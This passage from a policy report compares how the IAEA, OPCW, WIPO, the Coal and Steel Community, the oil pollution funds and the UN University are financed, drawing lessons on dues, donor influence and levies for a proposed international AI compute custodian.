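The size of that surcharge depends on the fourth category's share of the scale. Suppose its members have 30 per cent of all base rates and the unshielded members have 60 per cent. The discount then removes 12 per cent of 30, or 3.6 points, from the safeguards bill. Spread over 60 points, this raises each unshielded member's safeguards dues by 6 per cent. The table applies these assumed shares to two states, a least developed country in the fourth category and an unshielded state with Germany's UN share.

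| | Shielded state | Unshielded state |
|---|---|---|
| UN share | 0.010% | 5.692% |
| Base rate | 0.0096% | 5.476% |
| Dues for other work | €25,600 | €14.6 million |
| Safeguards dues at the base rate | €16,600 | €9.4 million |
| Adjustment | × 0.88 | × 1.06 |
| Safeguards dues owed | €14,600 | €10.0 million |
| Total | €40,200 | €24.6 million |

Shielding saves the poorer state about €2,000 a year. On these assumptions, the whole category saves about €6.2 million, a small share of the budget. Shielding mattered more when the discounts were larger, because unshielded members then paid for most of any increase in inspections. This gave them an extra reason to keep the safeguards budget down, even though many of them wanted more inspections.

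The formula does not depend on how many inspections a state receives, so a state with dozens of reactors pays the same as one with none if their economies are alike. The OPCW bills inspected states for some of its verification costs, but the Agency expects to recover only about €1.5 million a year under its safeguards agreements.

### Work that members approve and do not pay for

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) uses the term "unfunded" for activities that the regular budget does not pay for and that need extrabudgetary money. Members approve a plan that includes this work, and the secretariat then looks for donors.

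The Agency's plan for 2026 comes to €758.9 million. The regular budget, funded by dues and the Agency's small earnings, covers €442.1 million, or about 58 per cent. Unfunded operating work accounts for another €159.4 million, or 21 per cent, and unfunded buildings and equipment for €28.2 million. The rest is technical cooperation, mostly aid projects in developing countries, which also depends largely on voluntary money.

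Safeguards depend less on donors than the Agency as a whole does. The amounts in the table are in millions of euros.

| Nuclear verification | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, operating | 171.4 | 171.4 |
| Regular budget, capital | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Unfunded, operating | 40.2 | 34.9 |
| Unfunded, capital | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Total | 223.7 | 214.2 |
| Unfunded share | 23% | 19% |

The agency's dependence on donors is clearest in its capital budget. Members provide €1 million in 2026 for major safeguards investments and hope that donors will provide eleven times as much. Members can easily save money here because an inspectorate can postpone new equipment for a year or two without missing an inspection. As a result, donors decide when, and perhaps whether, the inspectors get better tools.

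Nuclear security, which means helping states keep nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, is in a much weaker financial position. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget in 2026, and the plan leaves €43.0 million, or 85 per cent of the programme, for donors to fund. The EU (2026) told the Agency's budget committee in May that this work was "overly reliant" on extrabudgetary money.

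The unfunded category is useful because it lets members see the whole plan, including what will not happen if nobody gives. A budget that left this work out would look complete. But the category also makes underfunding easier, because a government can support an inspection programme in the Board of Governors, the 35-member body that oversees the Agency, and still vote against paying for it.

This happened on a larger scale in 2025. The secretariat proposed raising the budget for 2026 and 2027 only by expected inflation, 3.8 per cent a year, but members agreed to no increase. This left the Agency with €16.8 million less than proposed for 2026 and €34.2 million less for 2027, a total of €51 million. If prices rise as expected, the safeguards budget will buy about 7 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025, while the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing.

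The EU's position shows why this is hard to change. It warned in May that repeated zero nominal growth could not go on without affecting the Agency's work and that safeguards would probably need more money, but it then supported the frozen budget "in the spirit of consensus".

Voluntary contributions to the Agency have grown relative to dues. When the Agency had 168 members, they paid about $400 million a year in dues and gave another $158 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Budget Cuts Threaten Global Security*. That was 40 cents in voluntary contributions for every dollar of dues. In 2024, members owed €423.3 million in dues and donors gave €248.4 million in money, or 59 cents for every euro of dues, according to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Both voluntary totals include development projects as well as inspections, so they do not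 show the trend for safeguards alone.

Voluntary income also varies more than assessed income. From 2023 to 2024 the Agency's assessed income rose by 2 per cent while its voluntary income fell by 11 per cent. Money for helping Ukraine protect its nuclear sites fell the most, by €23.2 million. Contributions to the Nuclear Security Fund, which pays for most of the security programme, fell by €4.2 million. Meanwhile salary costs rose, partly because the Agency had created more posts that depend on voluntary money.

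### What the donors' money buys

Governments provide much of their help for inspectors in kind rather than in cash. Under national support programmes, they lend the Agency experts, train its inspectors, develop equipment and analyse samples in their own laboratories. A government with a large nuclear industry already has the specialists and machines, so lending them is cheaper than paying the Agency to acquire its own.

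The arrangement makes sense for both sides. Inspectors need instruments that can detect a few particles of uranium in a smear of dust, and the Agency could not afford a network of laboratories like the one the American government built for its weapons programme. But a donor can stop a support programme without a vote at the Agency in Vienna.

In January 2025 the United States did so more or less by accident. On his first day in office, President Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days, which also suspended two programmes that connected the Agency's inspectors with American nuclear laboratories. According to the Bengali news site Bongshomoy, the programmes helped to recruit, train and equip inspectors, taught them how to take environmental samples, and tested the samples they brought back. The State Department paid for the programmes, so they counted as aid. The government later restored one of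 the two.

Few people in Washington can have wanted this result, since the administration was pressing Iran over its nuclear programme and the inspectors were the main source of public evidence about it. Terry Wallace, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, called the policy disastrous. Governments are more likely to withhold dues deliberately, because dues are well known, but a support programme can stop because an official in the donor's capital has put it in the wrong budget category.

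Voluntary money also helped to pay for monitoring the 2015 Iran deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The deal gave the Agency extra inspection duties that the regular budget had not provided for, and the Agency asked members for voluntary contributions. The 2026 budget still has a heading for "other verification activities", which probably covers special mandates like this one. The regular budget provides €3.2 million under that heading and leaves €5.0 million to donors, but it covers about three quarters of the cost of ordinary safeguards, including capital.

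Relying on voluntary contributions for special mandates is awkward because these are often the most politically sensitive inspections. If the governments that negotiated a deal also pay to monitor it, the inspected state can say that the inspectors work for the other side. Paying from members' dues would weaken that complaint, although the largest contributors would be much the same.

### Whether donors have bought findings

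Donors could influence what an inspection agency concludes about a state, or which work it does and how well. The evidence that they influence the work is fairly strong. Nuclear security has grown into a €50 million programme that the members as a whole mostly decline to pay for, and donors choose which new safeguards equipment to develop. John Tilemann and John Carlson, the nuclear diplomats who criticized zero growth, warned in The Korea Times that extrabudgetary money can give donors disproportionate influence over the Agency's priorities. Tilemann knows these arrangements from serving as chief of staff to two of the Agency's directors general, but he does not give an example of a donor changing a finding.

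Two well-known cases count against the idea that donors control findings. In March 2003 the Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States was about to invade Iraq, partly on the claim that it had. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the Agency kept reporting for about another year that Iran was within the deal's limits. In both cases the United States, the Agency's largest payer and also a large donor, had an obvious interest in a different answer.

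The Agency also has technical protections against falsified results. It codes the samples it sends to national laboratories so that analysts do not know which country they come from, and it can send parts of one sample to laboratories in different countries. An American laboratory that wanted to incriminate a particular state would not know which sample to falsify, and another laboratory might contradict it. A custodian that relied on donors' engineers to test chips could use the same method.

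Iranian officials have long accused the Agency of serving Western governments, and they blamed its reports for preparing the way for the American and Israeli attacks of June 2025. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, has replied to such charges mainly by pointing to what Iran's safeguards agreement requires. In his November 2025 statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025), he welcomed the access Iran had given to almost all the undamaged facilities and asked for access to the bombed ones and to the stocks of enriched uranium. His welcome suggests that the Agency was not looking only for faults, but the statement does not prove much about whether its earlier reports were impartial, because a biased agency would also have asked for access to missing uranium.

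At the Agency's General Conference in September 2026, Alexei Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, said the Agency should name those responsible for attacks on nuclear plants instead of only recording the attacks, according to *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*, a report in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya. He blamed Ukraine for attacks around the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia controls.

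The Agency needs permission from both sides to keep its staff at the plant and to arrange local ceasefires for repairing power lines. That explains its silence about who attacked more simply than a wish to please the donors who pay for much of its help to Ukraine, because the silence also disappoints Ukraine and its supporters whenever they blame Russia.

Grossi's own remarks are a recent example of how a large payer can affect what a secretariat's head says. In August 2026, while he was a candidate for UN Secretary-General, an audience in Washington asked him about the money the United States was withholding from the UN. He said he did not find the withholding "illogical", but added that states were obliged to pay their dues, according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He also said that other large contributors agreed in private with much of the American criticism.

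He may simply have believed this. But the United States could veto his candidacy, and his agency was waiting for American dues, so he had strong reasons to be polite even without a threat. The remark concerned the UN's management rather than an inspection, so it is evidence of caution in public statements, not of altered findings.

The cases of Iraq and Iran are also limited evidence for how a custodian would behave. The United States and China are nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty does not require them to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. As a result, the Agency rarely makes a damaging finding about its two largest payers. ElBaradei disappointed Washington over Iraq, but he did not have to tell it to close an American plant. A custodian would constantly have to rule on requests from American and Chinese companies, and the Agency's record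 provides very little evidence of how its inspectors would behave in that position.

### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

The Agency was briefly short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024, when it collected 97 per cent of that year's dues. At the end of 2024 members owed €48.8 million, including older debts, or 11.5 per cent of a year's assessment.

In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that late payments had caused a serious liquidity problem. The EU (2025) replied that all its members had paid in full for 2025 and earlier years. The United States had planned in September to pay the $33.3 million it still owed for the year.

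Unpaid dues had reached €124.2 million by the time the Agency presented its 2025 accounts, about €75 million more than at the end of 2024. The EU (2026) called the increase "unprecedented" and described the total as nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, though it was closer to 28 per cent. The increase is less than one year of American dues, so a single large payer could have caused all of it.

In early June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including those with the largest assessments, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Grossi warned that without significant payments the Agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations.

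Those obligations make a shortage harder to manage than at UNESCO, which could lawfully do a little less of nearly everything. The Agency has signed safeguards agreements with individual states that commit it to inspect them, whether or not other members have paid. If it protects inspections, it has to cut something else first, such as reactor safety advice or laboratory work for poorer members.

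The agency also cannot save much without cutting spending on staff. Salaries and benefits take €324 million of the €436 million operating budget, which leaves €112 million for travel, equipment, contractors and the shared buildings. A full year of unpaid American dues would equal almost all of that. Travel takes only €18 million, but inspectors need it to reach the sites they inspect.

Tilemann and Carlson blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the dues and have increasingly failed to pay on time. They put that share at roughly $250 million, which looks a little high, since 45 per cent of the 2026 assessment is about €198 million. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on time.

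The runway formula gives a date close to Grossi's. If the two largest payers send nothing, everyone else pays in January, and the Agency has no reserve, then it can run at its normal rate for 55 per cent of the year, until about 20 July. A reserve equal to one month's spending would extend this to about 19 August. The match is partly coincidence, since many smaller members had not paid by June either and some members must have paid old debts.

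The secretariat has proposed a reserve of about that size by raising the Working Capital Fund to one twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million. The EU supports the increase but expected talks on the details in 2027, too late for the shortage the increase was meant to prevent. The new fund would cover a third of one year's American dues. Assuming the other members pay evenly through the year, it would last four months if only the United States stopped paying and a little over two if China stopped as well.

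At the end of 2024, the Agency held €931 million in cash and investments, more than twice its annual dues. Much of this belonged to development projects, special funds and programmes that donors had paid for in advance. An organization cannot normally spend a gift for a cancer clinic on inspectors' salaries, even if it expects to repay the money in the autumn. Heavy earmarking can therefore leave a secretariat unable to pay its staff even when it has plenty of money in the bank.

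Enough money must have arrived to keep the Agency open past August, because its General Conference met in September and it held a safeguards symposium with about 1,000 participants in November. But Tilemann and Carlson still described the crisis as ongoing in September. They add that even when the money eventually comes, its lateness forces the Agency to reschedule or cancel planned work.

Tilemann and Carlson call the delays "bullying behaviour", which suggests a purpose, but there is little public evidence of one. Neither the United States nor China seems to have attached a list of demands to its Agency dues, as the United States did with its UN dues. Like the UN, the Agency takes away the vote of a member that falls about two years behind, and Tilemann and Carlson think this has so far deterred long defaults.

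The largest gap in the inspectors' work in 2026 had little to do with money. Grossi told the General Conference that the Agency had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran and, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, had done no verification there for more than six months. By November it had gone about 18 months without reliable knowledge of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Turkish report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*. Full funding would not have given inspectors access to those sites, but it would let the Agency send a large team quickly if Iran agreed to readmit them.

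### The American limits of October 2026

In October 2026 reports appeared that Washington was limiting its payments to both the Agency and the OPCW. Andrea Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, pointed out that this contradicted the State Department, which had itself identified the two bodies as directly advancing "U.S. national security, economic interests, and global stability". Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran and does not usually defend international organizations.

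The details are clearer for the OPCW. *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's summary of a Washington Post report, reports the State Department's explanation that it constantly assessed whether the OPCW could manage American taxpayers' money responsibly. The department also said it supported the mission but wanted the organization to be as effective as possible within its budget. This comes close to making dues conditional on good management, although the department named no reform that would release the money.

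The summary also wrongly gives the whole OPCW budget, about $90 million, as the American dues. The United States had left four fifths of its dues unpaid, which came to €13.6 million. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) puts the OPCW budget at €83 million ($91 million). The unpaid American dues were about two thirds of what was missing from that budget in November, so other members must have owed the rest.

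The shortage made it easy for Iran to criticize the United States. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Washington of "crippling" the chemical weapons inspectors while claiming to worry about chemical weapons, according to Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026). He had a motive for the accusation, since he was also denying press reports that Iran planned to use such weapons itself. Critics of Western money usually object that it gives donors control over inspectors, but Araghchi objected that the United States was depriving them of funds.

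American voluntary money for the Agency was separate from American dues. According to OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, the US budget office had approved $95 million for the IAEA from a State Department account for nonproliferation and related work, covering fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Another line of $30 million depended on reimbursements that the department expected to collect. At the exchange rate in Deutsch's report, $95 million is about €87 million, or roughly four fifths of a year's American dues.

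The approval allowed the department to spend the money but does not prove that all of it reached the IAEA. If it did, the United States was voluntarily giving large sums while withholding money it owed, which suggests that saving money was not its only aim. It may have preferred to give money whose use it could direct, including to American laboratories.

The mix could also come from American budgeting rather than a plan to gain influence. Congress votes dues and voluntary money in separate accounts, different offices manage them, and the account for dues has to cover the UN and dozens of other bodies. Either way, the Agency has to find donors for the equipment and wait for the dues that pay the people who use it.

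The OPCW may have lost both kinds of money. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Gregory Koblentz (2026) wrote in October that the United States had halted its funding of efforts to find and destroy chemical weapons.

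## Organizations funded by fees, levies and endowments

Nearly all of the IAEA's money comes from governments, which can pay late or not at all. Some international bodies instead get much of their income from companies that use their services, a levy on an industry, or investments. Governments then have less money to withhold in a dispute, though the income can still be lost in other ways.

| Body | Who pays | Who collects | What can interrupt the money |
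|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Patent and trademark applicants | The organization and national patent offices | Fewer applications, or a large country leaving the patent treaty |
| European Coal and Steel Community (1952–2002) | Coal and steel producers | Its executive | Falling output or prices, or a lower rate |
| International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds | Companies that receive oil by sea | The Funds, using volumes that states report | Missing reports, unpaid bills, sanctions |
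| OPCW (part of its income) | States with declared chemical weapons or weapons factories | The OPCW | Late or disputed payments, or the end of the work |
| United Nations University (part of its income) | Past donors, through investments | The UN, as trustee | Losses on the investments |

### Patent fees at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, runs a shared filing system that lets a company seeking patents in many countries start with one international application instead of a separate one in each. National patent offices then decide whether to grant the patents, so WIPO earns the same filing fee either way. An AI compute custodian that earned money only from the permits it granted would have a reason to grant more of them.

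WIPO expects income of 945 million Swiss francs for 2026 and 2027, according to its *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27*. Fees make up 96 per cent of this, and patent fees alone make up 76 per cent. Members' dues come to 35.2 million francs, less than 4 per cent. The members in the highest class, including the United States, each owe about 1.14 million francs a year (25 units of 45,579 francs), so WIPO would lose less than a day's income if one of them missed a year's payment.

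In 2017 WIPO proposed cutting dues by about 10 per cent, to 31.3 million francs for two years (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). Dues are now higher than that, so the cut either did not go through or did not last.

Governments could still interfere with the fees. Applicants usually pay through a national patent office, which passes on WIPO's share, and a country can leave the patent treaty. Applicants in China, the United States and Japan file well over half of all international applications, so losing any of the three would hurt WIPO far more than unpaid dues would. But a government that left would make it harder for its own companies to get patents abroad, while a government that withholds UN dues does its companies no such direct harm.

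WIPO's income also depends on how many applications it receives. It expects 560,100 international patent applications over the two years, with an average fee income of about 1,280 francs each. It plans to spend 885.1 million francs, which leaves a margin of about 60 million before accounting adjustments for items such as depreciation and future staff benefits. A fall of about 8 per cent in patent fees would eliminate that margin. After the adjustments, WIPO expects a surplus of 7.6 million francs, which a fall of about 1 per cent in patent fees would eliminate.

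WIPO was already looking for other sources of revenue in 2018 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018), but it has not reduced its dependence on patent fees. They covered 75 per cent of its budget in 2016 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017), about the same share as today.

So far the pressure has been mild. WIPO's 2026–27 budget projects 2.8 per cent less income than the previous one, but raises spending by 3.2 per cent without adding permanent posts. WIPO based its fee estimates on its chief economist's low scenario, so some of the expected fall in income reflects caution.

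The heaviest users pay for a good deal of work that benefits others. WIPO classes 207 million francs, or 23 per cent of its spending, as development work, and applicants in a few large economies pay for most of it. Those applicants have a reason to prefer lower fees, and their governments help set the fees.

### The coal and steel levy

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) was the first of the organizations that grew into the European Union. Six countries, including France and West Germany, created it to run a common market in coal and steel. Its executive, the High Authority, could charge producers a levy directly. Because of this levy, the High Authority did not have to rely on government subsidies from January 1953, according to ECSC (1954).

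The ECSC levy worked like a small tax on output. The High Authority set an average value per tonne for each product, and a firm owed its tonnage times that value times the levy rate. At an average value of 100 and a rate of 0.3 per cent, a producer owed 0.30 per tonne. Steelmakers could deduct some of the coal they used because the mine had already paid the levy on it. *High Authority Decision No 2-52 ECSC (23 December 1952)* sets out the method of assessment and collection.

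A second decision of the same day, *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC (23 December 1952)*, set the rates. The levy started at 0.3 per cent and was to rise by 0.2 percentage points every two months, reaching a maximum of 0.9 per cent in July 1953. The treaty set a ceiling of 1 per cent.

No government could stop this money by leaving it out of a national budget. The High Authority could add a surcharge when a firm paid late, and national courts had to enforce its financial decisions. It therefore had much better means of collecting money than the UN, although it still relied on national authorities to enforce judgments against firms that refused to pay.

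The pressure was on the rate instead. The High Authority began cutting it in 1955, and by the 1960s it was less than half its 0.9 per cent peak. Later, when governments were trying to hold down inflation, opponents of an increase argued that it would be a psychological blow to the coal and steel industries. They also pointed out that the Community could collect more without raising the rate. If the average value of a product rises from 100 to 130, the revenue from a 0.3 per cent levy rises from 0.30 to 0.39 per tonne.

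In this respect a levy does better than dues held to zero nominal growth. But revenue from a levy on output falls when the industry shrinks. In a steel slump, the Community collected less when it had more redundant workers to help.

The Community could also borrow, which UN bodies usually cannot do on any scale. *The borrowing policy of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Tosolini, 2024) puts the amount at up to $26 billion between 1954 and 1997. The Community's levy income gave lenders some reassurance. But the treaty let it borrow only to lend to companies, so it could not have used the loans to pay its staff if the levy had failed.

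The levy was then wound down along with the Community. The treaty was due to expire in July 2002, and the budget fell from 331 million ecus (the European unit of account before the euro) in 1995 to 241 million in 1996, according to CORDIS's *ECSC budget for 1996*.

### Oil companies and missing reports

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, based in London, compensate people for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover all of it. The main one, the 1992 Fund, has 121 member states. A smaller Supplementary Fund pays further compensation in countries that have joined both.

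Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute to the IOPC Funds in proportion to its volume. Each state reports how much each company received, and the Funds then bill the companies. In November 2025 members approved levies of £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. That is between two and three pence a tonne on roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of oil.

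The cost is spread more widely than at the UN. Companies in India received 17.3 per cent of the oil reported for 2024, those in Japan 10.0 per cent and those in South Korea 9.8 per cent, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026). These three countries together account for 37 per cent, while the UN's three largest payers cover 49 per cent of its regular budget. The Funds also do not depend on the UN's two largest payers, since the United States is not a member and China takes part only for Hong Kong.

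Reporting is the weak point, because the Funds do not know whom to bill if a state does not report which companies received oil. At the end of 2025, 30 members of the 1992 Fund had reports missing, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). The Dominican Republic had reports outstanding for every year since 1999, and Syria for every year since 2009.

Most big importers report, so the missing reports cover only a small share of the oil. By October 2025 the 1992 Fund had received reports for 2024 from 95 of the 124 states and territories that owed them, covering an estimated 97 per cent of the expected oil (IOPC Funds, 2025). If the other 3 per cent escapes the levy, companies elsewhere pay about £1 million more between them. The oil estimate is less reliable for states that have not reported for many years, because the Funds have little recent information about them.

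A stronger penalty may improve reporting. Under its treaty, the Supplementary Fund can refuse compensation for a spill if the state concerned has not filed its reports. By the end of 2025, only one of its members, Congo, had failed to report for 2024 (IOPC Funds, 2026). Most members are fairly rich countries that would probably report anyway, so the penalty explains only part of the high reporting rate.

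The Supplementary Fund also has a minimum charge. When it raises a levy, each member contributes as if its companies had received at least one million tonnes, and the government pays any difference. Ten states were below that level in 2024 but owed nothing, because the fund had no spills to cover and its members decided not to raise a levy.

Even with good reports, companies may be unable to pay. *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*, in Lloyd's List, reports that sanctions have prevented payments from Iran. The Funds have waived the interest Iran owes since 2023, and they still cover oil spills there. The payer was willing, or claimed to be, but other governments blocked the transfer. An international body that bills companies through ordinary banks could lose money in the same way, even if none of its members wanted to cut its funding.

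The Funds have few ways to make a state enforce payment at home. In 2026 their director reminded member states that the treaties oblige them to make sure their companies contribute, using national law if necessary (IOPC Funds, 2026).

### Billing the states under inspection

The OPCW gets most of its money from dues, but it also bills some of the states it inspects. Under Articles IV and V of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that declares chemical weapons or the factories that made them must pay to destroy them and to have OPCW inspectors verify the work. Dues pay for inspections of ordinary chemical plants.

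The rule seems fair, since states that never built chemical weapons should not have to pay for inspecting those that did. But the OPCW bills inspected states after the inspections, so they owe it money for work it has already done.

A leaked cable from the US Embassy in The Hague (2004) describes an attempt to deal with the resulting disputes. Under one option, states would pay inspection bills within 90 days, even if they disputed part of them. If the dispute remained unsettled after a year, the state would get the disputed amount back as a credit against future bills. One participant, Schulz, pleaded with the others not to let minor disputes hold up 95 per cent of the money.

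Schulz also suggested that a state unhappy with the secretariat's practices could pay less on later bills. This could have let states pressure the OPCW over how it carried out inspections, for example over how many inspectors it sent. The cable is an American diplomat's account of a negotiation, so it does not show that any state did this. A custodian that billed AI companies for inspections afterwards could face the same bargaining.

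Late payment was still a problem sixteen years later. In September 2020 the OPCW warned that unless it soon received significant payments of dues and inspection bills, it would have to use part or all of its working capital fund by the end of the year (OPCW, 2020). Its financial advisers had expressed serious concern about both kinds of late payment in June and July. In January 2024 its accounts still listed unpaid inspection bills from 2023 or earlier (OPCW, 2024).

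By then much of this income was ending. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons in July 2023, which left states with little to reimburse. The reimbursements had also made American payments less predictable. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists changes in inspection costs among the reasons American dues vary from year to year.

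Cost recovery works worst when a state says it cannot pay or hides its weapons, which may be when inspections matter most. Syria said in 2013 that it could not afford to destroy its chemical weapons, and other governments paid for most of the operation. A state that hides weapons does not pay for inspections of them before they are found.

### The United Nations University's endowment

The United Nations University (UNU) is a group of 13 research institutes with its headquarters in Tokyo. It relies on gifts and on an endowment, a fund it invests so it can spend part of the returns. It gets no dues and no money from the UN's regular budget. Japan, as the main host, gave much of the original money, and other host governments later endowed some of the institutes.

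The United Nations University expects its endowment to provide $35.9 million in 2026-2027, or 30 per cent of its $118.3 million budget (*UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027*, 2025). Each year it may withdraw up to 5 per cent of the fund's five-year average market value, and it currently withdraws 4.5 per cent. At that rate, a yearly withdrawal of about $18 million implies an average value of about $400 million.

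The endowment's actual share of income is probably closer to a fifth, because the university budgets only for gifts that donors have already confirmed, and other gifts usually arrive later. In 2022–23 it received $157.1 million in total, of which $32.9 million, or 21 per cent, came from the endowment.

The five-year average gives the university time to adjust when markets fall. The table shows what would happen if a $400 million fund lost a quarter of its value and did not recover. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

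| Year | Value of the fund | Five-year average | Yearly draw at 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 400 | 400 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 300 | 380 | 17.1 |
| 2 | 300 | 360 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 300 | 340 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 300 | 320 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 300 | 300 | 13.5 |

The university would eventually lose a quarter of this income, but only 5 per cent of it in the first year. UNESCO, by contrast, had two months to absorb its loss in 2011.

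The university's small biotechnology programme in Caracas is the best example of this protection. Venezuela has lost its vote at the UN over unpaid dues, and the programme's budget includes no new money from the Venezuelan government. The programme will still spend $1.14 million in 2026–27, 93 per cent of it from its endowment and the rest from savings.

Institutes with little endowment are more exposed to changes in other funding. The environment institute in Bonn gets only $249,000 from the fund, and its budget fell by 21 per cent as large projects ended. The water institute in Canada has no endowment, but its budget more than doubled, partly because its host government promised more. The budget of the institute in Ghana fell by a quarter even though more than half of its money comes from the fund.

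The university has avoided the UN's cash crisis, but it is using up its savings. At the start of 2026, its uncommitted surplus could cover about nine months of spending. The amount it plans to use in this budget will reduce that to about four months. Its headquarters also lost income because Japan contributes in yen, which had fallen against the dollar.

An endowment that pays out 4.5 per cent a year must be about 22 times the annual budget it covers. At that rate, the university would need about $1.3 billion to cover its whole planned budget, more than three times what it has. The OPCW would need about €1.8 billion to cover its budget of €83 million, and the IAEA would need about €3.8 billion to cover the part of its regular budget that pays for inspections. Governments that struggle to pay one year's dues on time are unlikely to contribute such sums at once.

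That may be why newer institutes rarely get endowments. In its early years the university could persuade host governments to provide them, but later hosts offered only operating money for a limited period. Its governing council now urges caution about opening new institutes unless the host provides a significant endowment.

### Whether members lose control

Governments have a reasonable objection to letting an international body have its own income. A secretariat that depends on their contributions has to justify itself to them every year. Without that pressure, it could raise its charges, expand, or ignore its members.

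Members of these bodies have mostly kept control by approving budgets and setting charges, even when they supply little of the money. WIPO's members review its budget before each two-year period. For 2026–27, their budget committee reviewed the plan sector by sector and agreed several changes, which WIPO lists. Members approved the budget in July 2025, according to WIPO's *Results, Budget, Risk and Performance*. Members can also use the committee to oppose particular spending. Ukraine called on WIPO to stop funding certain activities, according to the Ukrainian National Office for Intellectual Property and Innovations.

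This control can be fairly weak in practice. Some of the committee's changes to the 2026–27 budget were minor, such as moving three performance indicators and adding a sentence about evaluation. Izquierdo's *No Breakthroughs at WIPO* describes a later session that left disputes over budget transparency and technical assistance unresolved. When members cannot agree on what to change, the secretariat's plan tends to stand. But the same happens at organizations funded by dues, so fee income is not the main cause.

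Members of the oil pollution funds have tighter control. Their assemblies set the budget and the levy each year, and the record of the November 2025 meetings includes resolutions on missing reports and unpaid contributions (IOPC Funds, 2025). The Funds raise most of their money for particular spills, so the amount depends on need. The decision not to raise a levy for the Supplementary Fund shows that a body with the power to charge an industry does not have to use it every year.

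The objection has more force for the Coal and Steel Community. Its executive set the levy rate itself, up to the 1 per cent ceiling, without needing governments' approval each year. Other institutions gained some influence over time. In November 1977 a decision by governments, the Council of the European Communities' *77/729/ECSC* (1977), changed how much of the Community's administrative spending the levy would cover. The European Commission, which had taken over from the High Authority, still set the rate, but by the 1980s it routinely asked the European Parliament for its opinion first, according to the Commission's *Aide-memoire on the fixing of the ECSC levy rate* (1987).

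Governments have the least direct control over the United Nations University. The heads of the UN and UNESCO appoint its council, and the appointed members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The council approves the budget and limits withdrawals from the endowment. It reports to the General Assembly and UNESCO's executive board, and the UN Board of Auditors examines the university's accounts each year (*Financial report and audited financial statements*, 2025). This is probably enough supervision for a research body, but governments would want more say over an organization that could refuse their requests.

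When an organization has its own income, a single large payer can no longer cut off its funding after being outvoted by other members. Supporters of withholding would count that as a loss. WIPO's large members can still hold up a budget they dislike, but under WIPO's rules, spending continues at the previous level if members do not adopt a new budget in time. One government can therefore stop the budget from growing but cannot shut the organization down.

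## What statistical studies find about earmarked money and secretariat behaviour

In each of the cases so far, several things changed at once, so it is hard to tell what effect the funding had. Statistical studies can compare thousands of projects, or one agency's spending in many countries over decades. Most cover earmarked contributions to aid and refugee agencies. They suggest that earmarking makes an agency's work more expensive and perhaps slightly worse, but that donors redirect a secretariat less than one would expect from their share of its income.

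### How the UN came to accept earmarking

The political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Money and multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help determine who governs an organization, since an earmarked gift leaves the other members little to decide. Graham traces how the UN became "an increasingly bilateral United Nations" as it moved from mandatory dues to restricted gifts.

The UN's supporters introduced earmarking. In *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, Graham argues that states hoping to expand the UN's work had more reason to offer donors control than states hoping to constrain it. In 1967 the UN Development Programme, which runs aid projects, made the seemingly technical change of lifting its ban on earmarking. Graham concludes in *Transforming International Institutions* that small changes to funding rules in the 1940s and 1960s eventually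 sidelined joint decisions in the twenty-first century.

Wealthy states can also use earmarking to gain control that they lack under equal voting. Graham and Serdaru's *Power, Control, and the Logic of Substitution in Institutional Design* compares international funds for climate projects. Funds attached to development banks use weighted voting. At funds within the UN system, where members expect equal votes, wealthy states pushed for rules that let them earmark. Earmarking gave them some of the control that the US Congress had sought through weighted voting in the Kassebaum amendment.

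Graham's work is mostly historical, so it explains who changed the rules and why better than it measures the effect. Decades passed between the 1967 decision and the boom in earmarking. The end of the Cold War and pressure on aid budgets also encouraged donors to earmark.

### Whether earmarked money replaced core money

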